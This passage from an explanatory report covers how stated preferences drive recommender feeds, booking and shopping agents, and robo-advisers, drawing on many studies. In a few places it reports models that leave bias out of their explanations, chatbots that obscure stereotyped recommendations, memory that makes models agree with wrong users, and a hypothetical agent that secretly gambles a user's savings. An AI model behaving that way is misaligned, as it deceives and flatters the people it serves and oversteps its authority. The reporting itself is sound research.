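People gave more approval to the videos they had asked for but spent less time watching them. Meta didn't randomise this comparison, so the videos may differ in other ways. For example, if videos on requested topics tend to be shorter, people would spend less time on each one even if they enjoyed it just as much.

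The boost may explain part of the lower watching time. An ordinary recommendation reaches the top because the models predict strong reactions, while a boosted one can get there with a weaker prediction, as Ruth's hill-walking video did. This would tend to make reactions of every kind worse for requested videos, so the higher share of likes is fairly good evidence that people do want these topics. However, a person who has just edited a list called "Your Algorithm" may tap "like" to train the feed, whatever they think of the video.

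The requested recommendations got 1.9 times the rate of likes, 26% more time per showing, and 8.4 percentage points fewer skips than videos that people watched through Instagram's search. But people who search would be expected to skip more, because they are often looking for one particular thing and flick past results until they find it.

None of these figures comes from asking people whether the change to their feed was the one they wanted.

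### A simpler design for news

Few organisations have Meta's data or staff, and a small news service may have to build something much simpler. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers faced this problem when building POPROX, a daily newsletter used for recommender experiments. POPROX has sent subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press articles since January 2025.

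New subscribers rate 14 topics on a five-point scale from "Not at all interested" to "Very interested", and can change their ratings at any time. Together, the ratings can carry up to 32 bits of information, more than ten times as much as one choice from a menu of eight. The ratings can also show dislike, which a list of ticked topics can't.

POPROX's main ranking model had no input for these ratings. Like Substack's feed, it compares numerical representations of subscribers and articles, but it builds an article's representation only from its headline, and a subscriber's only from the headlines they have clicked. Higley's team worked around this by treating the written definition of each topic as if it were a headline. A subscriber who likes science gets a representation based on the definition of "science", much as though they had clicked on an article about it.

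The system builds one representation of the topics a subscriber likes and another of those they dislike. It scores each article against both and subtracts the second score from the first. In another invented example, a reader loves politics and hates sport. A story about public money for a football stadium scores 0.7 for interest and 0.5 for disinterest, for a total of 0.2. It ranks below a health story that scores 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 0.3, even though the reader might have wanted to know about the money. The system then merges the topic-based ranking with the click-based one to choose the day's articles.

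Higley and colleagues report that this works acceptably for people with narrow interests, but they doubt that one representation can cover a wide range of specific interests. They also don't know how heavily to weight the ratings relative to clicks. They searched the news recommendation research and found no papers that used declared interests, such as those from an onboarding survey, as a signal of what readers want. They suspect this is because public datasets contain plenty of clicks but no declared interests.

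That gap is specific to news. Guo and colleagues cite several earlier projects in which people could edit a written profile or a set of topics to change their recommendations. But developers still have little guidance on how to combine ratings and clicks. Standard offline tests measure how well a system predicts the next click, and few check whether it does what the reader asked. The POPROX team relies largely on what it calls "taste-testing", which means looking at the recommendations and judging whether they seem right.

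CLEAR addresses the same question partly through timing. It gives a new request extra weight, then lets behaviour take over. This might work badly in a newsletter, because many subscribers read the headlines and never click. POPROX could send someone science stories for a month without learning whether they were welcome. Surveys could provide that information, but very few subscribers answered the short weekly ones that POPROX sent. For subscribers who neither click nor answer surveys, topic ratings may remain the best evidence of their interests for as long as they subscribe.

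### After the boost

Whenever the boost puts hill walking first, Ruth's feed shows a video with a predicted-reaction score of 0.50 instead of an available one with 0.60. A company that cared only about her next reaction would never do this. The boost makes sense as a way to gather data, because the ranking models can't learn how Ruth responds to hill-walking videos until she sees some.

Guo and colleagues similarly describe CLEAR as a loop that imports videos on a new topic, teaches the recommender through the user's responses, and then collects suitable videos that the recommender finds by itself. If those videos become scarce, CLEAR can resume importing. It never changes the ranking models directly, and they learn from Ruth's behaviour as they do with any other video.

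Once the boost has faded, only the first term of the formula remains, and the feed again maximises weighted predictions. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a relevance score that ranks reels by their predicted "value" to the user. Some of this value comes from predictions of things other than clicks and likes. For example, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, Meta uses a model trained on survey answers to predict whether a video will satisfy a user's interests.

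A declared interest can still have some influence after its boost ends. CLEAR may keep fetching hill-walking candidates, and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a person's interests among the signals that its predictions may use. As a signal, the label "hill walking" affects the ranking only as far as it helps predict how Ruth will react.

The outcome then depends heavily on the weights. In the worked example, watching to the end had a weight of 0.6 and liking 0.4. If the company had chosen 0.2 and 0.8 instead, both videos would have scored 0.40 and the smallest boost would have put hill walking first, even with Ruth making the same request and behaving the same way. The choice of weights seems to matter in practice, since requested videos on Reels got more likes and less watching time.

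Letting a boost fade makes sense because people seldom update their settings. Someone who adds "wedding planning" will probably not want table decorations two years later. Behaviour is a convenient sign of the change, but it can mislead, as it did when Ruth quit the jumping. Trattner points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, are frightened by it, or are checking whether it is true. Reactions can also conflict with direct requests, since Meta noted in 2022 that some people like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content.

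Trattner argues that controls should make the scope and duration of a request clear. The argument mainly concerns requests to see less, since a user might want to reduce a topic, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice. The same idea would work for requests to see more. Ruth could ask for hill walking until September, and the feed could drop it after her holiday. On Instagram, "hill walking" stays on her list until she deletes it, but Meta decides when to stop giving it extra weight.

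## From a profile field to an assistant's actions

Meta can change a number to adjust how strongly a request for "hill walking" affects Ruth's feed. An assistant that books hotels for Ruth may contain no such number, and its developer may not know how much her profile affects what it books.

### Three routes from a label to an action

The simplest way to turn a label into actions is a rule table that maps each label to a ready-made plan, as Fitbod does with its goals. A label can also select an instruction that the company wrote in advance, which the software sends to a language model with the user's request. A third way is to put the profile itself into the model's context (all the text the model works from), and the model infers what the label implies. Hermes Agent uses its profile file this way.

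An ordinary language model computes p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of the next word given the words so far. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) express personalisation by adding a term U for the user, which gives p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, U). On the third route, U is the text of the profile.

Suppose the text is this:

> Ruth. Budget traveller. Bad knee. Travels with her sister. Likes short answers.

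Ruth asks the assistant to book five nights for her walking holiday. The Station Inn costs €60 a night, but it is 3 km from the footpath and its only free room is up two flights of stairs. The Mill House costs €85 and has a ground-floor room next to the path.

In a rule table, "budget traveller" might mean a limit of €70 a night. The software drops the Mill House from the list and books the Station Inn without considering the traveller's knees, because the table has no entry for them.

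A prewritten instruction might be "Book the cheapest suitable hotel, unless a clearly better one costs at most 20% more." The Mill House costs 42% more, so the assistant would probably still book the Station Inn, unless Ruth mentions her knee when she asks. The rule may not suit her, but anyone at the company can read it and change 20% to 50%.

With the whole profile in its context, the model might book the Mill House because of the knee or the Station Inn because of the budget. Nobody has written down how many euros a night a ground-floor room is worth to a budget traveller with a bad knee, so the company has to measure the trade-off.

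A tester could vary the Mill House's price, keep everything else fixed, and run the booking 100 times at each price. Suppose the assistant picks each hotel half the time when the Mill House costs €95 without the words "budget traveller", and when it costs €65 with them. The label has then cut the extra amount the assistant will spend on the better room from €35 a night to €5, and Ruth could say whether €5 is right.

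Asking the model for its reasons would be easier, but it may leave some out. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports a randomised audit of seven language models that recommended doctors. Their choices depended mostly on ratings and price, but also on a doctor's position in the list and, slightly, on the gender and ethnicity suggested by the doctor's name. The models never mentioned the effect of the names in their explanations.

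### A sentence about the user

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of trade-off in shopping agents. Each agent had two product pages open in a mock online store and had to add the "best" product to its cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products, whose ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and whose prices differed by at most 50%. They sometimes added a persuasive line to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models.

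The first tests used agents that knew nothing about the user. The table shows how many percentage points an advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 |
| o4 Mini | 81 | 12 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 9 | 13 |
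| People | 5 | 9 | — |

The last row comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each, and their figures for rating and price are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the agents seemed to go by ratings first and use price to break ties.

Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a sentence about the user. The sentence about price was either "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user is willing to pay more for a better product." Other sentences covered the user's trust in ratings, in experts, or in a combination of the two main attributes, price and rating. The stated preference tended to decide the purchase, and the other attributes lost most of their influence. The agents bought the recommended product almost every time if the user valued expert recommendations, but the recommendations had almost no effect if the user distrusted experts.

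Cherep and colleagues conclude that profiles work less like fine adjustments and more like "categorical switches". An agent that simply switches to the cheaper hotel would serve Ruth badly, because she would happily accept the stairs to save €60 a night but not to save €5. Similarly, in separate tests without profiles, once one product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further had little effect on the agents' choices.

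The experiment makes switching look somewhat worse than it is. The agents knew only one or two things about the user, and the products were similar, so choosing by price alone was often sensible. The human participants chose without any profile, so it is unclear whether a human assistant would have reacted less strongly to "tight budget". A real profile would also give the agent more to weigh, provided it can find the relevant parts.

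### Finding the right preference and applying it

*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps. It has ten invented users with twelve preferences each, and 480 tasks for a store, a discussion forum and a map site. Each request is incomplete without the user's preferences. For example, the travel time from one university to another depends on whether the user drives or cycles. Half of the tasks depend on one preference and half on two.

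The agents attempted the tasks with no profile, with the user's full profile, and with only the relevant preference. The table shows the percentage they completed.

| Model | No profile | Full profile | Relevant preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8 | 68 | 83 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9 | 56 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 51 | 71 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 9 | 46 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 42 | 63 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7 | 25 | 41 |

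With a profile, the best agent completed two thirds of the tasks, up from fewer than one in ten. Removing the irrelevant preferences added another 15 to 21 points, which is roughly what agents lost by having to find the right preference among twelve. A real profile can hold many more than twelve, so the loss in a product could be larger.

Even when the agents had the right preference, they failed 17% to 59% of the tasks. Not all of these failures came from misunderstanding the user, because the agents also had to operate a website. In a related test, where agents had to work out preferences from records of past browsing, they often acted on the right preference but clicked the wrong thing, kept repeating the same steps or didn't stop when they had finished.

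That test was much harder. The software found the relevant record for 72% of the tasks, but no agent completed more than 16%. Agents did worst on tasks that depended on two preferences. GPT-5.4 completed 5% of these, compared with 20% of the tasks that depended on one. Shin and colleagues also gave some agents the records of a user with opposite tastes. Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 16% to 7.5%, about the same as with no profile. So the improvement came from having the right user's records, and extra text alone didn't help.

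Phone agents have similar trouble with requests like "order me lunch". In Chen, Lu and colleagues' *KnowU-Bench* (2026), even strong models completed fewer than half of these tasks, mostly because they asked poor questions or followed only some of the user's preferences.

### Old habits and current needs

Profiles also go out of date. Ruth may have told her assistant last year that she didn't mind stairs. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested how agents handle outdated preferences, using simulated bookings in 16 areas such as flights, restaurants and phone plans. Each agent received a request, a dated list of the user's past preferences, and standing instructions, including to choose the cheapest option that met the user's requirements. It then chose among six options. In most cases, one of the six was correct.

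In one version, Liu added an old note that contradicted a newer one. For example, a user who now wanted a nonstop flight had once asked for the cheapest flight, nonstop or not. Across 17 models, the share of runs that violated the current requirement rose only from 19% to 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seem good at following the more recent of two dated notes, which is a reason to keep dates in a profile, as OpenClaw now does.

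The 19% is the bigger problem, since those agents had no contradictory note to confuse them. In 14% of the runs without such a note, the agent booked the cheapest option even though the user's notes ruled it out. This fell to 4% when the user repeated the requirement partway through the task, so the models could act on the preference but didn't do so reliably when it was only in the profile. This may be because the instruction to find the cheapest suitable option drew attention to the price and away from what counted as suitable.

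Agents also ignored users' habits they should have followed. When the user wanted an optional extra, the agents left it out of 40% of bookings. If the website had already ticked the box for it, they left it out of only 22%, but they also bought it for 11% of the users who didn't want it. In another version, according to the profile, the user was undecided and wanted to be asked before booking, but the agents asked only 46% of the time.

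The models Liu tested all have downloadable weights, and some are tiny. In runs without added complications, the share of correct picks ranged from 13% to 93%, so the best closed models might make fewer of these mistakes. But a simple program with handwritten rules picked correctly every time from the same information. Its vocabulary linked each phrase in the notes to a feature of the options, much like the rule table on the first route. Where a company can list in advance everything a label might mean, handwritten rules may still be the best approach. It is harder to list everything Ruth's knee rules out, because that depends on the hotel, the path and how much she walked the day before.

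### Facts that don't belong in the answer

The profiles in these tests always contained something the agent needed. In ordinary use, most requests involve little of the profile, and the assistant has to ignore the rest.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that simply adds the preference to the request may recommend fast, loud tracks. Feng and colleagues collected hundreds of pairs of preferences and requests, and asked models to judge whether each preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. Human annotators recognised 86% of the preferences that should be ignored. DeepSeek-V3 recognised 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and a small Qwen model 6%, even though they were prompted to consider whether the preference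 applied.

When several irrelevant preferences appeared at once, the humans dismissed all of them in 75% of cases, while no model did so in more than 12%. Feng and colleagues suspect that more capable models are worse at this because they pay closer attention to everything in their context. The results only partly support that, since the small Qwen model did worst on single preferences.

Their remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied. In symbols, with i for the user's intent, q for the request and m for the stored preferences,

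P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

Suppose Ruth's profile suggests that 70% of her music requests are for something with a strong beat and 30% are for something calm. She asks for "something to help me sleep". Suppose also that people use this wording 2% of the time when they want a strong beat and 40% of the time when they want calm music. Multiplying each share of requests by the matching chance of this wording gives 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for a strong beat and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for calm music, so the chance that she wants calm music is 0.12 / 0.134, or about 90%. The profile still affects the result, but the wording of the request outweighs it. This method improved the models' accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of known errors from a commercial assistant.

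*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a memory of the user lowered models' scores for appropriate answers by 26% to 61%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model without a memory can't bring up irrelevant facts from it. But memory also made the models more inclined to agree with users who were wrong. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements related to a user's interests fell from 81 out of 100 without a memory to between 38 and 44 with one. This was partly because the memory systems retrieved facts about the user even for unrelated questions. Filtering the retrieved facts helped somewhat, but often made the assistant worse at using the facts it needed.

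These studies rely on researchers' judgments of what a user would want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead reports what 87 people thought of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, written with and without facts from their history. The researchers also varied the model's instruction. The ordinary one told it to use memories where relevant, the conservative one to use them only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, and the aggressive one to use them whenever possible.

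| Instruction and model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, all models | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Ordinary, all models | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Aggressive, all models | 35% | 49% | 16% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 60% | 10% |

The same sort of profile made answers better with two of the models and much worse with the third. The wording of the instruction also mattered, so a company that puts a profile in the context still has some control over how the model uses it. The effect would be smaller for a typical question, because the study used the 15 questions per person where memories changed the answer most. People's preferences were also a little unstable, as ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and picked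 the same side 68% of the time.

The study also tested whether software could judge answers in place of the users. Among the pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model, which scores answers for use in training, chose it 81%. If a company tuned its assistant with judges like these, the assistant would probably personalise more than its users want.

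### Guesses about the person

An assistant can also add details to a profile that the user never mentioned. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person, typically a job and a hobby or two, and asked for things like a birthday gift, a weekend itinerary or a description of the person's home. Another model checked each claim about the person against the three facts, and agreed with a human checker 95% of the time on which claims went too far.

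Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims had no reasonable basis in the facts. On average, 31% of claims were invented and 10.5% were stereotypes, such as giving a software engineer a modern, functional apartment. The rate was 27% for the gift, where a climber could get climbing gear, and 58% for the description of the home. The higher figure is partly due to the question, since nobody could describe a stranger's home from three facts without making things up. The models often don't separate evidence from guesswork when writing, but they can when that is the task. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer about the person, only 1% to 5% of the answers were wrong.

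Booking a hotel is closer to choosing a gift than to describing a home, because the assistant can stick to what it knows. But it can still guess, and a guess can end up in the profile. In a small pilot with two invented users, GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. They still included "urban professional lifestyle" after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier notes, which explains some of the growth.

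Stereotypes are more harmful when they restrict what a person gets to see. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested university recommendations for students described in the prompt as high-class or low-class. One model, Mistral, suggested universities with a 41% lower reputation score for the low-class students. Cheaper universities may suit a student with little money, but many prestigious ones offer scholarships, and a student who never sees them may not apply. The label "budget traveller" could have a similar effect if an assistant hides good hotels that are offering a discount.

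Labels about identity can do this even when they have no obvious bearing on the request. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it, and that the chatbots obscured this when asked. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) compared the choices agents made when acting for users who differed only in race, gender identity or political ideology. It found bias in 506 of 804 combinations of everyday activity and trait. The audit was looking for bias, so this doesn't mean that 63% of ordinary decisions are biased. But it found cases in all 17 areas of daily life it covered, including many that regulators don't usually examine.

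An assistant can still guess wrong about a user whose profile states the truth. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users told language models their gender at the start of a conversation and later mentioned things stereotypically associated with another gender. Every model tested made some assumptions that contradicted what the user had said.

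## From a risk questionnaire to an investment portfolio

An assistant that books Ruth's hotel may have no written figure for how much a ground-floor room is worth to her, but automated investment advisers, known as robo-advisers, do use a figure of this kind. They turn each new client's questionnaire answers into a number for how much risk the client should take, and use that number to choose a portfolio.

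*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a leading Chinese robo-adviser classifies its clients. Clients answer 11 questions on subjects such as income, debts, investment experience and tolerance for losses. Each answer earns points, and the total, from 18 to 89, puts the client in one of five categories, C1 to C5. Clients with 39 to 68 points are in C4, and those with 69 or more are in C5, the most risk-tolerant category. Clients who say they prefer a 4% return with no loss of capital go into C1 regardless of their total.

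The category limits which products a client can buy and steers them towards one of three ready-made strategies. The "Aggressive" strategy targets 47% in Chinese and US shares, and "Stable" targets 24%. Clients of this firm still approve each trade. In the US, the software typically invests automatically once the client has finished the questionnaire and opened an account.

### The formula

Most robo-advisers use mean-variance analysis, which weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance, the square of its volatility. In the simplest version, the software chooses the share of savings in stocks, w, that maximises

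wμ − ½γσ²w²

Here μ is the return the firm expects from stocks beyond that of a safe account, σ is the volatility of stocks, and γ is the client's risk aversion. Setting the derivative to zero gives the standard single-period rule that Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, take as their starting point:

w* = μ / (γσ²)

Suppose Ruth has €20,000 in savings, and the firm expects an excess return of 5% a year with a volatility of 16%. The variance is 0.16², or 0.0256.

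| Risk aversion | Share in stocks | Ruth's loss if stocks fall 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | €5,900 |
| 3 | 65% | €3,900 |
| 4 | 49% | €2,900 |
| 8 | 24% | €1,500 |

If one category stands for a risk aversion of 2 and the next for 4, moving Ruth up a category halves her stocks.

The formula also shows how much a client loses when the questionnaire gets her risk aversion wrong. Suppose Ruth's risk aversion is really 4, but the questionnaire puts it at 2. She then holds twice the stocks that suit her, and the expression the software was supposed to maximise falls to zero, the same as if she held no stocks, because by her own standards the extra risk cancels out the whole benefit of investing. If the questionnaire instead doubles her risk aversion, she holds half the stocks that suit her and loses only a quarter of the benefit. In general, the fraction lost is (w/w* − 1)², so a firm that can't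 tell which of two categories a client belongs in has a reason to choose the more cautious one.

Only γ describes the client. The other two numbers are the firm's forecasts, and they also change the result. With an expected excess return of 4%, for example, a risk aversion of 2 gives 78% in stocks. Ruth's age, her income and the date she needs the money affect this calculation only if the firm allows for them when it sets γ. Some firms measure these things separately. The Schwab questionnaire used in *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) has two questions to score time horizon and five to score risk tolerance. Separate scores matter because a client may be willing to risk losses they can't afford.

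### How good the answers are

Tertilt and Scholz (2016) tested possible combinations of answers to the questionnaires of 13 robo-advisers from Germany, the UK and the US, and found that some firms asked questions that had no effect on the client's risk category. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) reports that most of the questionnaires also fell short of the usual standard for internal consistency, which measures whether questions meant to measure the same thing get answers that agree.

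AI chatbots that give investment advice have a similar problem, even when they receive plenty of information. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a list of 20 investment products. They worked out which facts about the clients best predicted the models' portfolios. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. The weight was spread more evenly in the largest GPT-5.4 model.

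Even an answer that matters this much can change with the order of the options, as in other surveys. Yan and colleagues asked more than 3,000 experienced US investors how large a loss they could tolerate in a year. The share who chose a 40% loss was 28% when that option came last and 39% when it came first.

The Chinese robo-adviser then tried the same reversal on 7,141 clients with real money at stake. Putting the boldest answers first raised the average score by 3.35 points and the share of clients in C5 from 48% to 57%. Among clients who bought robo-advised products, those who saw the bold answers first put about 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy. The average purchase was 27,840 yuan. The estimated increase is imprecise, and the reversal also changed who invested, because clients who saw the bold answers first were 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy a robo-advised product.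 Yan and colleagues suspect that some of them decided not to buy because they found the suggested strategy too risky.

People also change their answers when the format stays the same. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked 3,712 people the same four-option question about risk in 2007 and 2009. In 2009, 41% chose a different option. The financial crisis came in between, but the average answer barely changed. In a separate study with no crisis, about a third of people changed their answers by at least two points on a 0–10 scale within six months.

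Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect on advice by giving seven AI models the details of 800 of the US households and changing only the risk answer, from the one given in 2007 to the one given in 2009. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most about 4 points. The advice was least stable for people under 40, who changed their answers more often and whose advice moved further when they did.

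Statisticians have a standard way to allow for an unreliable answer, which is to pull it towards what the client's other details predict:

estimate = prediction + λ(answer − prediction)

In the US survey, λ is 0.33. If people with Ruth's age, income and savings typically choose level 2 and she chooses level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.3. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it would with this correction. The exact figure depends on how much of the change in people's answers was noise, and on an assumption about how the models would treat a perfectly reliable answer.

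Simply warning the models that the answer was unreliable had the bad side effect of raising the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for clients who said they would take no financial risk. Some of these clients may have ticked the wrong box, but others meant their answer.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, each client's new answer was one level away from the old one, and the adviser asked about the difference. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models followed it fully. Real clients will often give vaguer replies than the scripted ones, but a firm that keeps old answers can easily ask this question.

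### When markets fall

A risk category matters most in a crash, when a client who holds too many stocks may panic and sell. Questionnaires often ask clients to imagine a crash, but Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, doubt that the answers capture how people feel when they actually lose money. They cite experiments in which people accepted more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones. These experiments used lotteries, so they are only indirect evidence about crashes, but they suggest that a client who says they would sell after a 40% loss might sell well before that.

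Stated risk attitudes are somewhat related to what people hold. In US data from 2022, each extra point on a 0–10 risk scale was associated with 0.9 percentage points more in stocks, after controlling for age, wealth and other factors. For a typical set of households, this implies about 26% in stocks at 0 and 37% at 10. Bakshi and colleagues' AI models recommended 48 to 72 percentage points more in stocks at 10 than at 0. Many people never get round to adjusting their investments, so the households' smaller range isn't necessarily the right one.

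Asking more often could keep a firm's estimate of a client's risk aversion current, but Capponi and colleagues show why it can also make the estimate worse. In their model, a client's risk aversion changes with age, personal circumstances and the state of the economy, but the client also overreacts to recent returns. In one of their examples, a bad quarter leads the client to report a risk aversion 30% above the true one. For Ruth, that would mean reporting 5.2 instead of 4, and the formula would cut her stocks from 49% to 38% just after prices had fallen.

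Asking less often averages out the market's ups and downs, but leaves the firm unaware of real changes for longer. With one set of values from these examples, Capponi and colleagues' approximate formula gives an average error in the client's risk tolerance of about 18% if the firm asks every month, 12% every four months, and 18% once a year. The best interval is longer for clients who overreact more and shorter for those whose lives change more often. Wealthfront, a US robo-adviser, similarly allowed one change of risk score a month, and encouraged people who tried more than three in a year to find another investment manager.

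Alsabah and colleagues propose software that learns from the client's choices instead of questionnaires. It occasionally asks the client to pick a portfolio, then uses the formula in reverse to find the risk aversion that would make that portfolio the best one. If Ruth picks 60% in stocks one month and 40% another, her implied risk aversion is 3.3 and then 4.9. The average is 4.1, which gives 48% in stocks. Each request takes the client's time, which the researchers value at about $30 a month for someone who spends an hour on it, so the software stops asking once it has enough choices. In their simulations, this did better than leaving the client to choose every month, even when they assigned no cost to the client's time, because averaging removed many of the client's mistakes.

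Averaging works only if the mistakes cancel out. If Ruth becomes too cautious every time the market falls, ten choices made in falling markets will all be wrong in the same direction. Alsabah and colleagues estimate a separate risk aversion for each state of the market and assume that clients are right on average in each, so their software would treat Ruth's caution in a crash as what she wants. Capponi and colleagues treat part of that caution as a mistake. They also argue that cutting stocks in a recession tends to give a worse return for the risk taken, even if the client's caution is genuine, and suggest keeping the mix steady throughout. Ruth's choices alone can't settle which approach is right, because she would sell stocks whether her preferences had changed or she was panicking.

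### What the rules require

US robo-advisers are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, so they have a legal duty to act in the client's best interest. The EU's rules on investment advice (MiFID II) require firms to find out about a client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and risk tolerance. Suitability rules also require firms to collect reliable information and check it for consistency. Official guidance for robo-advisers stresses the design of the questionnaire.

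These duties leave firms a lot of freedom over wording and scoring. When Tertilt and Scholz did their study, German advisers had to ask about risk, but no binding standard set the questions or the method for turning answers into a category. Bakshi and colleagues propose that firms also report how much their recommendation would change if the client answered again, though they don't claim that current rules require this.

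### How cautious should an agent be?

Agents that book travel or make purchases also have to take risks for their users. Ruth's agent might choose a train connection that saves an hour but leaves only six minutes to change platforms. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares two ways to decide how cautious such an agent should be. A "proxy agent" copies its own user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. An "off-the-shelf tool" comes in a few versions with different levels of caution set by the developer, and the user picks one.

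The case for a proxy is strongest when the agent represents someone, for example by sending emails in their name. It also depends on why people care about risk. Suppose Ruth's agent secretly stakes her savings on a very risky bet and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If she cares about risk only because it affects how much money she ends up with, she has lost nothing. If she also minds being exposed to danger, the agent has wronged her even though it won. People may also find it hard to trust an agent that takes much more or much less risk than they would.

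One reason to offer ready-made levels is that some users would choose recklessly, and a developer that helps them do so may share the blame for the harm. Another is that a professional's judgment can serve people better than their own habits. Someone who always chooses the safest investment may retire with much less money, which is why financial advisers tend to offer packages instead of letting clients control every choice.

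Clatterbuck and colleagues rely heavily on the practical argument that developers can't measure individual attitudes precisely enough to copy them. Different tests based on hypothetical lotteries give conflicting results even about which of two people is more cautious. Asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 works better. In a German survey of about 22,000 people, these ratings were a fairly reliable measure of general attitude to risk, and in related experiments they predicted choices with real money. Since the best measure is rough, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using it to sort people into five classes. For an international flight, the agent would get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours early, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour early.

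A single answer may not be reliable enough to sort people into even five classes. Any change of two or more points, except between 4 and 6, puts a person in a different class, and so do some one-point changes, such as from 3 to 4. If answers to the general question changed as much as the financial answers did in the six-month study, probably more than a third of users would get a different agent when signing up again six months later. General measures of risk attitude seem somewhat more stable than that. Clatterbuck and colleagues would also let the agent adjust as it observes the user's behavior.

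They would keep those adjustments within one area of life. People's attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and money correlate at around 0.5, loosely enough that someone like Ruth might happily risk missing a train but refuse to risk her knee on a steep descent.

Developers can also combine the two approaches, for example by copying the user's attitude to risk within fixed limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues see considerable advantages in ready-made levels if users can see how each one has performed. They point to a Schwab table as a model. It shows three portfolios with 30%, 60% and 80% in stocks, whose worst losses between 1970 and 2014 would have been 14%, 32% and 44%. A travel company could do the same for its agents by publishing how often the bold agent missed a connection and how long the cautious agent kept people waiting at the station.

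## Chosen labels compared with what people go on to do

People who tick their favourite topics in a news app also open articles every day, so their choices can be checked against their reading much sooner than a client's answers to a robo-adviser, which may not be tested until a market crash years later.

### Topics ticked and articles opened

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* compares stated preferences with clicks in one mobile news app, using six months of records from 2026. New users of the app must state their preferences and can change them later. For 698 users, the records included both a profile and clicks on articles with a known category.

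The audit uses two measures. One is whether the category a person clicked most is among their stated interests. The other is how far those interests overlap with the person's three most-clicked categories:

overlap = categories on both lists / categories on either list

Suppose Ruth ticks health, travel, science and food, and then clicks mostly on health, followed by politics and celebrity news. She ticked the category she clicked most, so she counts as a match. But she ticked or clicked six different categories in total, and only one was both ticked and clicked, so her overlap is 1/6, or 0.17.

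Some matches would happen by chance, so the audit repeated both measures after replacing each user's list, first with another user's interests and then with a random list of the same length in which popular categories were more likely to appear.

| List of interests | Top category on the list | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 77.2% | 0.23 |
| Another user's | 61.5% | 0.16 |
| Random | 54.8% | 0.14 |

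The 77% match rate is high partly because a single category received 69% of all clicks, so any list that included it was likely to match, even a stranger's. People's own lists did better than strangers' lists by about two fifths of the difference between a stranger's score and a perfect one.

The overlap of 0.23 is low partly because of how it was measured. The other list has only three categories, so someone who ticks four can score at most 0.75, and someone who ticks ten at most 0.3. Many users had also clicked only a few times. Among those with at least five clicks the overlap was 0.30, but it was barely higher among those with at least ten.

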